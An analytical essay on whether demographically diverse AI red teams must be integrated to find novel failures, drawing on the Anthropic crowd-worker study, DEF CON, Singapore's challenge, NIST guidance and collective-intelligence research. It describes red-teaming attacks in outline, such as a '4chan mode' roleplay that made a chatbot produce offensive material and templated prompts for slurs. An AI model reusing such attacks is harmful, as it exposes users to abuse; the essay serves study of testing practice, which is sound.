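# Demographic diversity and team integration in AI red teaming

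## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

AI red teaming means probing an AI system to make it fail, so that its developers can fix or weigh the failures before or after release. People who run such tests are often advised to recruit testers of different genders, ethnicities and cultures, because a uniform team may overlook failures that a mixed one would catch. In *Inclusion unlocks the creative potential of gender diversity in teams*, Vedres and Vásárhelyi (2023) concluded from the records of video-game developers that gender diversity raises creativity only when the women on a team have strong ties to the rest of it. Whether this condition also applies to the search for new AI failures depends on how one interprets it, and several of its terms are less precise than they seem.

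### Finding a failure and judging one

The name "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recounts that in 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy, and that in American Cold War simulations the red team played the Soviet Union. Computer security borrowed the term for professionals who try to break into a network while a blue team defends it, and AI developers borrowed it from computer security. Attacking a chatbot may involve no hacking. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models (the systems behind chatbots) by typing to them. Their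 tasks included getting a model to give a confident wrong answer to a maths problem and extracting a fake credit card number.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That definition is broad. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed published exercises and research and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria of success, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes the term as covering a broad range of practices. Some of these have no human testers, since one language model can attack another. The claim about diversity concerns people, and it presupposes something like the view of Majumdar and colleagues that red teaming is "fundamentally a team exercise".

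A red team searches for flaws, preferably before they turn into incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Including implicit policies matters because no developer can list every insult in every language, and an unlisted insult is still a flaw.

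A safety panel, by contrast, is a group of people who judge whether an AI system's outputs are harmful or break a rule. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces a typical task from a dataset in which 173 raters in India and the United States read conversations with a chatbot and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether its last reply was unsafe for any reason. Working panels are usually much smaller. According to *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which is about text-to-image systems, real evaluations often collect only three to five responses per item and average them into a single verdict of safe or unsafe.

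The two jobs require different abilities. A tester has to think of an input that nobody has tried, while a panel member has to see what is wrong with an output they are given. One exercise may include both jobs. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 specialists from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to test four language models for cultural bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) records that the testers flagged 2,209 responses and that trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them, about six in ten. An online round the following month, with 308 participants, had almost the same acceptance rate. Counting flags would therefore greatly overstate what the testers found.

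Background knowledge matters at both stages, as a single word can show. Suppose a user in Singapore asks a chatbot for a joke about a new neighbour from Mumbai, and the reply calls the neighbour a "ceca". Most English speakers would think this was a typing error. Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, explain that the letters stand for the Comprehensive Economic Cooperation Agreement, a trade agreement between Singapore and India, and that speakers of Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, use them as a slur for Indian nationals. (Their examples come from online forums rather than chatbots.) A tester who doesn't know the word is unlikely to write a prompt that elicits it. A panel member who doesn't know it will rate the joke harmless, and if only one member in five knows it, averaging the five answers still produces a verdict of "safe". If that member explained the word before the vote,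 the other four might change their answers.

How much the panel's make-up matters depends on the kind of failure. Feffer and colleagues distinguish "dissentive" risks, whose definition and seriousness people may disagree about, from "consentive" risks, on which they agree. Hate speech is a dissentive risk, and a leak of someone's private data is a consentive one. Almost any panel will recognise a data leak as a failure, so diversity could help there mainly by producing the prompt that causes the leak. With hate speech, the panel's make-up may determine whether a finding is recorded as a failure.

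### Novelty, diversity, integration

A novel failure is a confirmed failure that differs in kind from those already on record or found by the comparison team. "Confirmed" means that someone other than the finder has judged it to be a failure. "In kind" means that rewording a prompt to exploit the same weakness doesn't produce a new failure, so whoever runs the comparison must set a rule in advance for when two failures are the same. The IMDA exercise used a rough version of this in its scoring. It gave a team ten bonus points for every ten unique exploits and told annotators to reward approaches that did not repeat a strategy. This standard is weaker than the definition here because a new prompt can trigger a failure that is already known.

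Novelty also differs from coverage, which is the share of existing failures that a team finds. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) treats coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", as the main aim of existing practice. Nobody knows the total number of failures in a real system, so a comparison of teams has to use counts of the failures each team found.

Composition is who is on the team, regardless of how the members interact. Demographic diversity, one feature of composition, is the spread of members over categories such as gender, ethnicity, age or region. A common measure is Blau's index, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each group. Five women and five men give 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the maximum for two groups, while one woman and nine men give 0.18. The index doesn't measure what members know. In the Singlish example, familiarity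 with the dialect is useful, and nationality is a fair but imperfect proxy for it. A Singaporean who grew up in Toronto may never have met the word, and a Canadian who has worked in Singapore for ten years probably has. The members of a gender-diverse team may also all speak the same dialect, in which case the team's gender score on the index has no bearing on this failure.

Integration is how strongly members of different groups are tied to each other and to the centre of the team's communication. Team researchers mostly call it inclusion. It is easy to overlook when planning a test. Feffer and colleagues' question bank for organisers has items on the team's diversity across relevant demographic characteristics, its expertise, and its balance of internal and external members, but none on whether the members will work together. Part of the difficulty is that "integration" can mean at least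 three things.

Integration can mean that testers talk during the task, in a shared room or message channel, so they can pass each other hints. Someone who hears that the name of a trade agreement works as an insult may then look for other innocent-looking words with the same history, in languages that the Singaporean colleague does not speak.

Integration can mean having worked together before. Former colleagues know who is good at what, and may take each other's odd suggestions more seriously than strangers would. Vedres and Vásárhelyi measured this form by counting the earlier games that two developers had both worked on. They acknowledge that they had no data on communication within the projects or on how accepted people felt.

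Other researchers call that sense of acceptance inclusion, by which they mean whether members feel that colleagues value them and listen to them. It is a feeling, so researchers learn about it by asking members. It matters to red teaming because a tester who expects colleagues to dismiss an uncertain finding may not report it, and unfamiliar kinds of failure are likely to appear first as uncertain findings.

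A team can be integrated in one sense but not in another. Strangers at a weekend competition may talk all day, while two testers who have done ten projects together may work from different cities and never compare notes. Someone who talks with teammates and has worked with them before may still feel ignored. Evidence about one form of integration therefore doesn't support a conclusion about another without further argument. The remedies differ too, because an organiser can quickly open a shared channel but cannot supply years of joint work.

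### The claim as an equation

Let Y be the number of novel failures a team finds, D its demographic diversity and I its integration, with D and I both running from 0 to 1. At I = 0 the members are isolated. The claim and its rivals then fit into one formula:

Y = b0 + b1·D + b2·I + b3·D·I

The constant b0 is what a uniform team of isolated members finds. The coefficient b1 is the gain from making that team diverse while leaving its members isolated, and b2 is the gain from integrating the uniform team. The last coefficient, b3, belongs to the product of diversity and integration and expresses an interaction effect, a case in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Collecting the terms that contain D shows how: moving from a uniform to a fully diverse team changes Y by b1 + b3·I, a quantity that varies with integration unless b3 is zero. (The coefficient b2 makes sense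 only if I stands for something a uniform team can have, such as talk during the task. If I stands for ties between women and men, an all-male team has no value of I.)

"Diversity helps only when the team is integrated" then means that diversity has no effect among isolated members (b1 = 0) and that its effect grows with integration (b3 > 0). Integration is therefore a necessary condition for diversity to help. Clark, Gilligan and Golder, in *A simple multivariate test for asymmetric hypotheses*, argue that ordinary interaction models of this form can handle claims of necessity, so "only" requires no special method.

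Under two rival hypotheses, diversity helps. In the first, composition alone is enough, so b1 is above 0 and b3 is 0. An organiser could then recruit varied testers, let them work at home and merge their lists. In the second, composition helps by itself and integration adds to the benefit, so b1 and b3 are both above 0. The numbers below are invented, with b0 set to 10 and b2 set to 2 in every row.

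| Hypothesis | b1 | b3 | Uniform, isolated | Uniform, integrated | Diverse, isolated | Diverse, integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity helps only when integrated | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| Composition alone suffices | 6 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Composition helps and integration adds to it | 3 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 18 |

The rows differ only in the column for diverse teams whose members are isolated. A study that compares a diverse, well-connected team with a uniform, well-connected one will find 18 against 12 whichever hypothesis is true, so it can't distinguish between them. Connecting a diverse team and watching it improve isn't enough either. Under "composition alone suffices" such a team still goes from 16 to 18, because talking helps every team a little. If testers who talk drift towards the same ideas, b3 could also be negative.

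A single number I does not distinguish between two forms of isolation. In one, everybody works alone and the organiser pools the results and removes duplicates; psychologists call this a nominal group. In the other, the majority work together while the minority members are left out of the conversation, which is closer to the video-game claim. In a nominal group, b1 is zero only if diverse people working separately find no more in total than similar people working separately. The Singaporean tester can still type her prompt alone and report the slur, so something would have to cancel her advantage. Perhaps she never thinks to look there without a nudge from a colleague, or the people who receive her report do not understand it. It is easier to see how the knowledge might go to waste in a divided team, since the majority may decide which leads to follow and which findings to submit.

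Readers can also misread b1 in a statistical model. Analysts often shift a variable so that zero stands for the average team. If average integration were 0.5, this shift would make the coefficient on diversity in the first row of the table 3, even though diversity does nothing for isolated members in that row. A reader who missed the shift could take the result as support for the third hypothesis. A small trial can lead to the opposite mistake, because finding no clear difference between diverse and uniform teams of isolated testers is weak support for b1 = 0 unless the estimate is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile gain.

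The value of b3 depends partly on the choice of model. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) gives an example in which the success rate is 0.6 with neither of two treatments, 0.8 with only the first and 0.3 with only the second. "No interaction" then means a rate of 0.5 with both treatments if effects add, but 0.4 if they multiply. Two analysts could therefore both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree over whether integration amplifies the benefit of diversity or just adds a separate benefit. The "only when" claim doesn't have this problem. If diversity has no benefit among isolated testers but some benefit among integrated ones, the interaction is positive on either scale, so the choice of scale matters only for deciding between the two rival claims.

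## Who tests AI systems for failures, and do the testers work together?

The rival hypotheses make different predictions only for diverse teams whose members are isolated, so it matters whether labs and event organisers run such teams. Feffer and colleagues collected six cases from public reports of recent red-teaming exercises. They warn that these cases cannot represent the full range of practice because companies disclose so little.

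| System tested | Organiser | Testers |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Subject experts |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Subject experts |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Subject experts |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Paid crowd workers |
| Models from several companies | DEF CON | People attending the event |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Language models |

Experts had far more time than crowds. Two of the reports mention six to seven months of testing before release, while crowd workers and event visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some experts also received versions of a model without its safety guardrails, but the crowds had only the ordinary programming interface. So if an expert team finds failures that a crowd misses, the experts' knowledge is only one possible reason.

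### Experts inside and outside the lab

Feffer and colleagues group a lab's employees and its outside recruits together as experts, but the difference between them matters for integration. Judging from ordinary office life rather than measurement, employees can usually talk during the task, and many will have worked together before, which covers two of the three meanings of integration. Sharing an employer doesn't guarantee the third, feeling that colleagues listen. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, examine organisational factors that make red teaming less effective in practice.

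Employees also have a conflict of interest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an internal team may never recommend a step as drastic as blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to make it happen. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The practical response has been to use both internal and external testers. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that labs trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

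OpenAI's red teaming programme at first concentrated on adversarial testing by the company's own staff. OpenAI then began working with outside experts, who helped it list the risks in their fields, and in 2023 it issued an open call for experts to join a standing network. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines the company's external red teaming as collaboration with domain experts to evaluate the capabilities and risks of its models and systems. OpenAI also chose the team that tested DALL·E 2, its image generator, for their expertise.

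OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists choosing the composition of the group as the first step in designing a campaign. The company matches members to the goals of the test and wants "people with diverse perspectives", giving kinds of expertise as examples. It names four key aspects of a campaign: the scope of the testing, the selection of members, the models they can access and the format of their final reports. The list does not cover whether people testing the same model share their findings before submitting their reports.

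A list of team members' fields is weak evidence about demographic diversity. If a chemist from Lagos and a lawyer from Lima join a team, the list records their expertise but not their nationalities.

### Paid crowd workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most fully documented exercises, in which Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its early chatbots. The company recruited 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork.

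Each worker typed a short description of a plan, then opened a chat window and tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. At every turn the assistant gave two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one, so each turn gave two chances to catch a bad reply. After a few turns the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Five such conversations made up one task, for which Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50. The instructions listed example topics and asked for creativity, but otherwise let workers choose what to try. The workers produced 38,961 attacks.

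The researchers also offered a short survey based on US census categories, which 115 workers completed. Sixty were women, 54 were men and one was non-binary. Ninety-four described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. Nobody was under 25 and only two were 65 or older. These figures give a Blau's index of about 0.51 for gender and 0.32 for ethnicity. *STAR* (2024), whose testers also lived in the United States, additionally reports the religion and disability status of its red teamers and annotators.

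These figures describe the workers, but a small share of them made most of the attacks. About 50 workers made some 80% of Anthropic's attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for the others. If most of those 50 were white women in their thirties, the attacks came from a far more uniform group than the survey suggests. Nobody can check, because the survey was anonymous. Ganguli and colleagues could see that some workers were much more effective than others, but they could not examine whether a worker's demographics affected the kind of attack or its success.

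Pay also shaped which attacks workers tried. Because they were paid by the set, they had reason to finish sets quickly, and some did so by reusing a template. They asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter for some target, then changed the target and the letter. Attacks made this way mostly probe a single weakness, so even a large number of them should add little to a count of novel failures.

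The crowd missed some attacks that Anthropic's own staff found. In informal tests, employees told one of the models to enter "4chan mode", and it produced offensive material typical of that message board. Ganguli and colleagues call this a roleplay attack and cite it as an example of a successful attack type missing from the crowd's data. They also saw no requests for malicious computer code, although the models had been trained partly on code. They thought someone might have tried this if more domain experts had taken part.

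The roleplay episode slightly supports pooling. Two groups with different backgrounds tested the same family of models, and their combined list was longer than the crowd's alone, without the groups needing to talk. But the relevant difference was probably familiarity with language models, which need not be related to gender or ethnicity. Conversation might also have helped, because a crowd worker who had heard of "4chan mode" could have tried a character from a Nigerian soap opera or a Korean gaming forum that nobody at Anthropic knew.

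The attack task was designed for one person at a chat window, but reviewers in the next stage could talk to each other. Three reviewers judged each of 1,000 randomly chosen attack transcripts. Anthropic used only Upwork freelancers as reviewers and connected them through Slack, a workplace messaging service, where they could ask questions, share examples and chat about other matters. It connected them for their well-being, because online safety professionals had told the researchers that people who read disturbing material need a sense of community.

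These reviewers did the job of a safety panel, and agreement was modest. Ganguli and colleagues measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 when they compared the attacker's own rating with those of the three reviewers. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and also leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Attackers may have judged differently because they knew what they had been aiming for, and the reviewers' views may also have converged because they shared examples. The study had no group of unconnected reviewers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the Slack channel contributed.

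### Public events

A public event brings in many more kinds of people but gives each of them very little time. Feffer and colleagues report that each visitor to DEF CON in 2023 could complete only one task. They also observe that crowds, including visitors to live events, typically concentrated on risks that were easy to attack successfully. Risks that take longer to attack may have gone untested. Someone with less than an hour to test a system has little chance to learn what others have tried or build on it.

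*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report by the research institute Data & Society, draws on a literature survey and interviews with practitioners. It describes public red teaming as a combination of two traditions. In the first, which came from the military through cybersecurity, professionals evaluate plans and systems. The second grew out of public concerns such as hacking and content moderation, which shaped how technology companies enlist ordinary users to check their systems. Testers in the first tradition arguably have more contact with each other. Professional attackers plan an operation together, whereas a user who flags an abusive post usually does it alone and never learns who else flagged it.

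Singapore's challenge, with its specialists from nine countries, had features of both, and its bonus points went to teams. A team score gives members a reason to share tricks with each other and hide them from everyone else. Integration should therefore be judged within teams, since an event can be far more diverse than any of its teams. If an organiser seats people by country, a Singaporean who knows that "ceca" is a slur will explain it to other Singaporeans, while the testers who could have looked for similar words in Portuguese or Thai sit at other tables. Mixed seating would let those testers hear the explanation without changing who takes part in the event.

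### How much do people still do?

Labs can also automate red teaming. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers and sorted them by method. The largest group, 42 papers, used AI to generate test cases or find errors. Twenty relied on people to try inputs and judge outputs by hand, 14 used algorithms that alter a prompt until it causes a failure, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a model's poor grasp of less common languages. At an OpenAI Forum event in 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said the company's red teaming combined internal teams, external experts and automated systems.

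This evidence doesn't show the human share of testing in 2026. Counts of papers don't measure hours of work, and the survey is more than two years old. The share would also depend on what is counted. A program can send thousands of prompts while a person writes one, so people might write a tiny fraction of the prompts but find a large fraction of the confirmed failures of a new kind. The claim about diversity depends on people's share of those new kinds of failures.

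Differences between people also affect automated testing. Ganguli and colleagues describe an early method that used one language model to attack another, starting from a dataset of about 5,000 conversations in which crowd workers had tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. Feffer and colleagues point out that this dataset covers only certain types of offensive reply, and that researchers used it to train the software that decides whether a reply is offensive. If none of the crowd workers knew a particular slur, the software may repeatedly fail to flag it, so the make-up of the crowd would still limit what automated testing can find. Newer systems may judge replies in other ways, but people still have to decide what those systems should look for.

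### What the official guidance asks for

The US government's most direct advice on who should be on a red team is in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary profile for generative AI that accompanies the agency's general framework for AI risk. NIST ties the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise. It writes that red teams whose members differ in demographic background and discipline "can be used to identify flaws" across the different settings in which people will use the system. For best results, NIST adds, a team should have expertise in the domain and be aware of social and cultural aspects of the place where the system will operate.

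All of this concerns who is on the team. The red-teaming passage contains no advice on whether members should talk to each other, have worked together before or have an equal say. Its wording is also weaker than summaries of such guidance may suggest. It states that diverse teams "can be used" to find flaws, but doesn't require them or claim that they find more.

The passage comes closest to describing joint work when it lists four types of red team. The first consists of members of the general public, preferably in large groups, and the second consists of specialists. The third combines the two. Where specialists are hard to find, NIST suggests having experts modify or verify prompts written by the public. The fourth pairs people with generative AI, which NIST thinks can cost less than using people alone. In the combined type, ideas need to pass only from the public to the experts, so a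 member of the public could submit a prompt and never learn that an expert had improved it. Under the definition of integration, this arrangement scores low even though it uses both groups' knowledge.

Elsewhere the profile does mention working together. Under one provision, the people who establish the context of an AI system should "reflect demographic diversity" and a broad range of expertise, and organisations should prioritise opportunities for interdisciplinary collaboration. Another calls for clear lines of communication about AI risks throughout an organisation. A third lists groupthink among the biases that plans for measuring risk may need to address. So NIST recognises that contact can help people and can also make them think alike, but it doesn't apply either idea to the members of a red team.

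The guidance is also subject to political change. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk framework. ("Inclusion" there is part of a political label and doesn't refer to network ties in teams.) NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the change among the agency's tasks. In June 2026 the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that version 1.0 was under revision and still listed the 2024 profile. In August the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) repeated the White House's instruction and noted that the new version was in progress.

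As NIST summarises it, the instruction names the framework and not the profile, so the sentence about demographically diverse red teams may remain for a while. The provision on context is more likely to change because the profile reproduces it from the framework. An editor could delete "demographic diversity" from it and leave the part on interdisciplinary collaboration. The official advice would then mention collaboration but not the demographic mix of the people collaborating. Such a change would reflect a policy decision and would not be evidence about whether diverse teams find more failures.

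### Leaving variety to chance, or working as a team

According to Feffer and colleagues, organisers either choose the risks to investigate in advance or give testers broad directions "in hopes that diversity" among them will lead them to explore many different risks. The second approach assumes that a diverse group is enough to produce a wide search, because people with different lives will have different worries. On this view, specific instructions might narrow the search by steering everyone towards the organiser's own concerns.

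This approach sometimes failed in practice because testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of risk, where harmful replies were easy to get. *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a white paper from the same university, Carnegie Mellon, also warns that broad aims can backfire by rewarding a focus on easy risks. The two papers overlap too much to count as independent evidence, but the explanation is plausible. If testers earn the same fee for drawing out an easy insult as for finding a failure that is harder to find, they have reason to go for the insult, whatever their age or profession.

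This counts against the way organisers ran those exercises more than against diversity. When incentives lead everyone to search the same area, differences between people have little effect on what they find. A fairer trial would give a varied crowd broad directions, plenty of time and other resources, but Feffer and colleagues saw that combination in none of their cases. They think it could widen the range of risks found, provided that experts help to evaluate the crowd's findings. An organiser could also get variety by assigning each tester a different area, which doesn't require testers to be diverse or to talk to each other. But then nobody searches an area the organiser hasn't thought of.

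Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming a team exercise by nature, and they view failure differently. They draw on cybersecurity experience and systems theory to distinguish red teaming of a model from red teaming of the whole system around it, throughout its development and use. They argue that effective work "requires multifunctional teams" that examine emergent risks, weaknesses of the system as a whole, and the interplay of technical and social factors.

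An invented case shows why testers might need to talk to each other to find such failures. A shop's chatbot can issue refunds once a customer confirms a request. A tester who speaks Tagalog notices that the bot treats a polite way of putting off an answer as a yes, and notes a minor language error. An engineer on the same exercise knows that a yes triggers a payment, and sees nothing wrong with that. Their separate reports would show one trivial flaw and one feature working as designed. Someone has to combine the two facts to see that the bot could issue a refund the customer hasn't confirmed. This is most likely to happen if the two testers talk, though an organiser who reads every report closely might also notice. By contrast, one person with the right knowledge can find a slur in a single reply.

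The argument therefore supports integration more strongly for failures that arise between the parts of a system than for failures in a single answer. It is also about job functions and expertise. The Tagalog speaker's background happens to matter in the example, but two people of the same gender, age and ethnicity could fill both roles if one of them knew the language.

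## What do collective-intelligence studies show about women, turn-taking and group performance?

A much-publicised argument for putting more women on teams comes from research on collective intelligence, a group's general ability to do well at many different tasks. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, found that groups scored higher when they had a larger share of women, when their members were good at reading emotions and when nobody dominated the conversation. These results are fairly indirect evidence on whether diverse red teams need integration, although they concern both who is in a group and how its members talk. Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing parts of them.

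### From ten correlations to one factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues tested whether groups show the same pattern, using 699 people in 192 groups. In their first study, they randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three and analysed each group's scores on five tasks: brainstorming, matrix reasoning (visual puzzles), moral reasoning, planning a shopping trip and typing. Their second study used a broader set of tasks with 152 groups of two to five people.

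In the first study, all ten pairs of the five tasks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis uses such correlations to find the weighted sum of task scores that captures the most variation between groups. Once the scores are on a common scale, each task contributes one unit of variation, for a total of five. The best sum would capture one unit, or 20%, if the tasks were uncorrelated, and 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12 units, or 42%, if every pair correlated at exactly 0.28.

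In the first study, the first factor explained just over 43% of the variance and the next factor explained 18%. In the second study, the figures were 44% and 20%. Woolley and colleagues named the first factor *c*, the collective-intelligence factor, and noted that the first factor in individual intelligence tests usually explains 30 to 50%. The 20% baseline shows that the first factor would explain some of the variance even if the tasks had nothing in common. When the analysis excluded variance specific to each task, the first factor explained 31% in the first study and 35% in the second.

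The *c* factor is useful only if it predicts performance on tasks outside the battery, and in both studies it did. In the first, each group also played checkers against a computer, and its *c* score correlated 0.52 with the result. The average intelligence of its members correlated only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. The second study used an architectural design problem. Individual intelligence predicted the performance of 63 people who worked alone, but group performance was significantly predicted by *c* and not by members' average intelligence. Across both studies, *c* correlated weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19).

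### Women, emotions and speaking turns

Woolley and colleagues then found that three measures predicted *c*, but cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not.

Members' average social sensitivity, measured with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, correlated 0.26 with *c*. In this test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the mental state that fits. In the subset of groups that wore badges recording who spoke, the variance in speaking turns correlated −0.41 with *c*, so groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower. The proportion of women correlated 0.23 with *c*, which means the two measures shared about 5% of their variation (0.23 squared).

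Women in the sample did better than men on the eyes test, which suggested that groups with more women work better together because their members are more socially sensitive. Woolley and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. They concluded that social sensitivity largely accounted for the link between women and *c*. The evidence was borderline, because their test statistic of 1.93 gives the reported probability of 0.03 only if one counts just effects in the expected direction, and about 0.05 if one counts effects in both directions. Mediation analysis also can't establish causes by itself, since some other trait could make people both better at the eyes test and more useful in groups.

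If the pathway is real, the share of women is a proxy for skill at reading moods, much as nationality is a proxy for knowing Singlish. An organiser could give applicants the eyes test and pick high scorers of any gender. The pathway also requires members to work together. A tester who reads colleagues' moods well may notice someone's half-formed idea and draw it out, but it's hard to see how the skill would help someone who types prompts alone at home. Woolley and colleagues didn't pool the work of people who had worked separately, so their results cannot show what a mixed set of isolated testers would find.

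### Why a share of women isn't diversity

The correlation of 0.23 is with the number of women in a group, which is different from gender diversity. A group of three can have zero, one, two or three women, and the group with three has the most women but no gender diversity.

| Women in a group of three | Share of women | Blau's index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
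| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Replacing the last man in a group with a woman raises the share of women but reduces gender diversity to zero. If scores keep rising with the share of women up to 100%, the finding favours an all-women group over a mixed one. In a sample of three-person groups with as many all-male as all-female groups, and as many with one woman as with two, the share of women would not correlate with Blau's index, a measure of diversity. Citing the finding in favour of mixed red teams therefore relies on a pattern that these correlations don't show.

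Research on collective intelligence does include a finding about diversity, but it concerns thinking styles. In a chapter for the OECD, Woolley reports that groups with moderate differences in cognitive style had the highest collective intelligence, while groups with large differences had trouble settling on a shared strategy. A red team could have that problem too, whatever its mix of genders.

The claim about red teams also requires an interaction between diversity and integration. Woolley and colleagues reported no test of whether the share of women mattered more in groups with more equal turn-taking. They put the share of women, social sensitivity and the variance in speaking turns into one regression, which estimated a separate effect for each. All three had similar predictive power, but only social sensitivity was statistically significant.

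Turn-taking is an imperfect measure of integration because it doesn't show which member is left out. In a group of two men and a woman, the variance in speaking turns is the same whether the quiet member is the woman, who is in the minority, or one of the men.

Brainstorming is the closest of the five tasks to red teaming, because it rewards ideas nobody else has had, yet in the first study it correlated only 0.38 with *c*, compared with 0.86 for matrix reasoning. Even 0.38 is inflated, because the brainstorming score is itself part of *c*. Its correlations with the other four tasks ranged from 0.12 to 0.30. If the share of women were linked to brainstorming only through *c*, the expected correlation between the two would be 0.23 × 0.38, or about 0.09.

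The gap between the tasks may be smaller than those figures suggest, because they come from just 40 groups. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) compiled loadings from several studies, which estimate how strongly each task is linked to the underlying factor. In Woolley's second study, brainstorming had a loading of 0.58, close to the 0.61 for matrix reasoning. Still, thinking of uses for a brick is much easier than finding a new way to make a model fail. Every use counts towards the score, whereas a red-teamer's idea is useful only if it makes the model misbehave. Studies of brainstorming itself, including one with 711 groups, avoid having to infer creativity from a general factor.

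### Does a single factor exist?

Most of the dispute over this research is about the factor itself. Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 106 groups in Britain and India. According to Rowe and colleagues, each study had a strong first factor that accounted for roughly 40 to 50% of the variation. But Bates and Gupta attributed it to members' individual intelligence, which they estimated explained about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no significant link with the share of women, social sensitivity or turn-taking.

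If Bates and Gupta are right, the advice for someone putting a team together would change from choosing people who get on well to choosing clever people. The disagreement may arise partly because they used tasks close to ordinary intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters, which members' intelligence-test scores ought to predict. Their null results on women and turn-taking are also weaker evidence against a link with group performance than they look. The largest of the three studies had 40 groups, and Rowe and colleagues calculate that a study of that size has a 37% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26.

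Credé and Howardson raised a different objection after reanalysing six samples, arguing that the tasks correlated too weakly and unevenly to support a general factor. In simulations, the groups' scores had almost nothing in common once they removed the variation from individual members. Rowe and colleagues thought this argument relied too heavily on a few low and negative correlations, which are also common in batteries of individual intelligence tests. Of the 171 correlations between group tasks that they collected, 163 were positive.

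Woolley, Kim and Malone replied to Credé and Howardson in a 2018 working paper, listed on the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Measuring Collective Intelligence* page. Riedl, Kim and colleagues later analysed much more data in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, which again explained about 44% of the variation. The share of women again predicted *c*, and social perceptiveness (another name for social sensitivity) mediated the relationship.

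These studies cover many groups, but they aren't an independent replication. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that the researchers had run all 22 studies themselves, that only about half had been published and that the analysis left out other published tests of collective intelligence. Results seem to depend on who runs the study. In their 2021 review, Rowe and colleagues found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor, while every attempt by an independent team had partly or completely failed.

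The contrast is worrying, although "failed" covers different outcomes. Bates and Gupta found a dominant factor, but their study counts as a failure because they explained the factor differently. Barlow and Dennis rejected the factor after testing 86 groups on only three tasks. Their first factor's 42% was less impressive than the same figure would be with five tasks, because the baseline is 33% with three tasks and 20% with five. Small samples, different tasks and analytic choices could all contribute to the split.

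Across nine results in the review by Rowe and colleagues, the collective-intelligence factor correlated 0.26 with performance on later tasks (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40), compared with 0.06 for members' average intelligence. Rowe and colleagues did not conclude that the factor is an illusion. However, eight of the nine results came from Woolley and her collaborators, and about 80% of the studies in the review were too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

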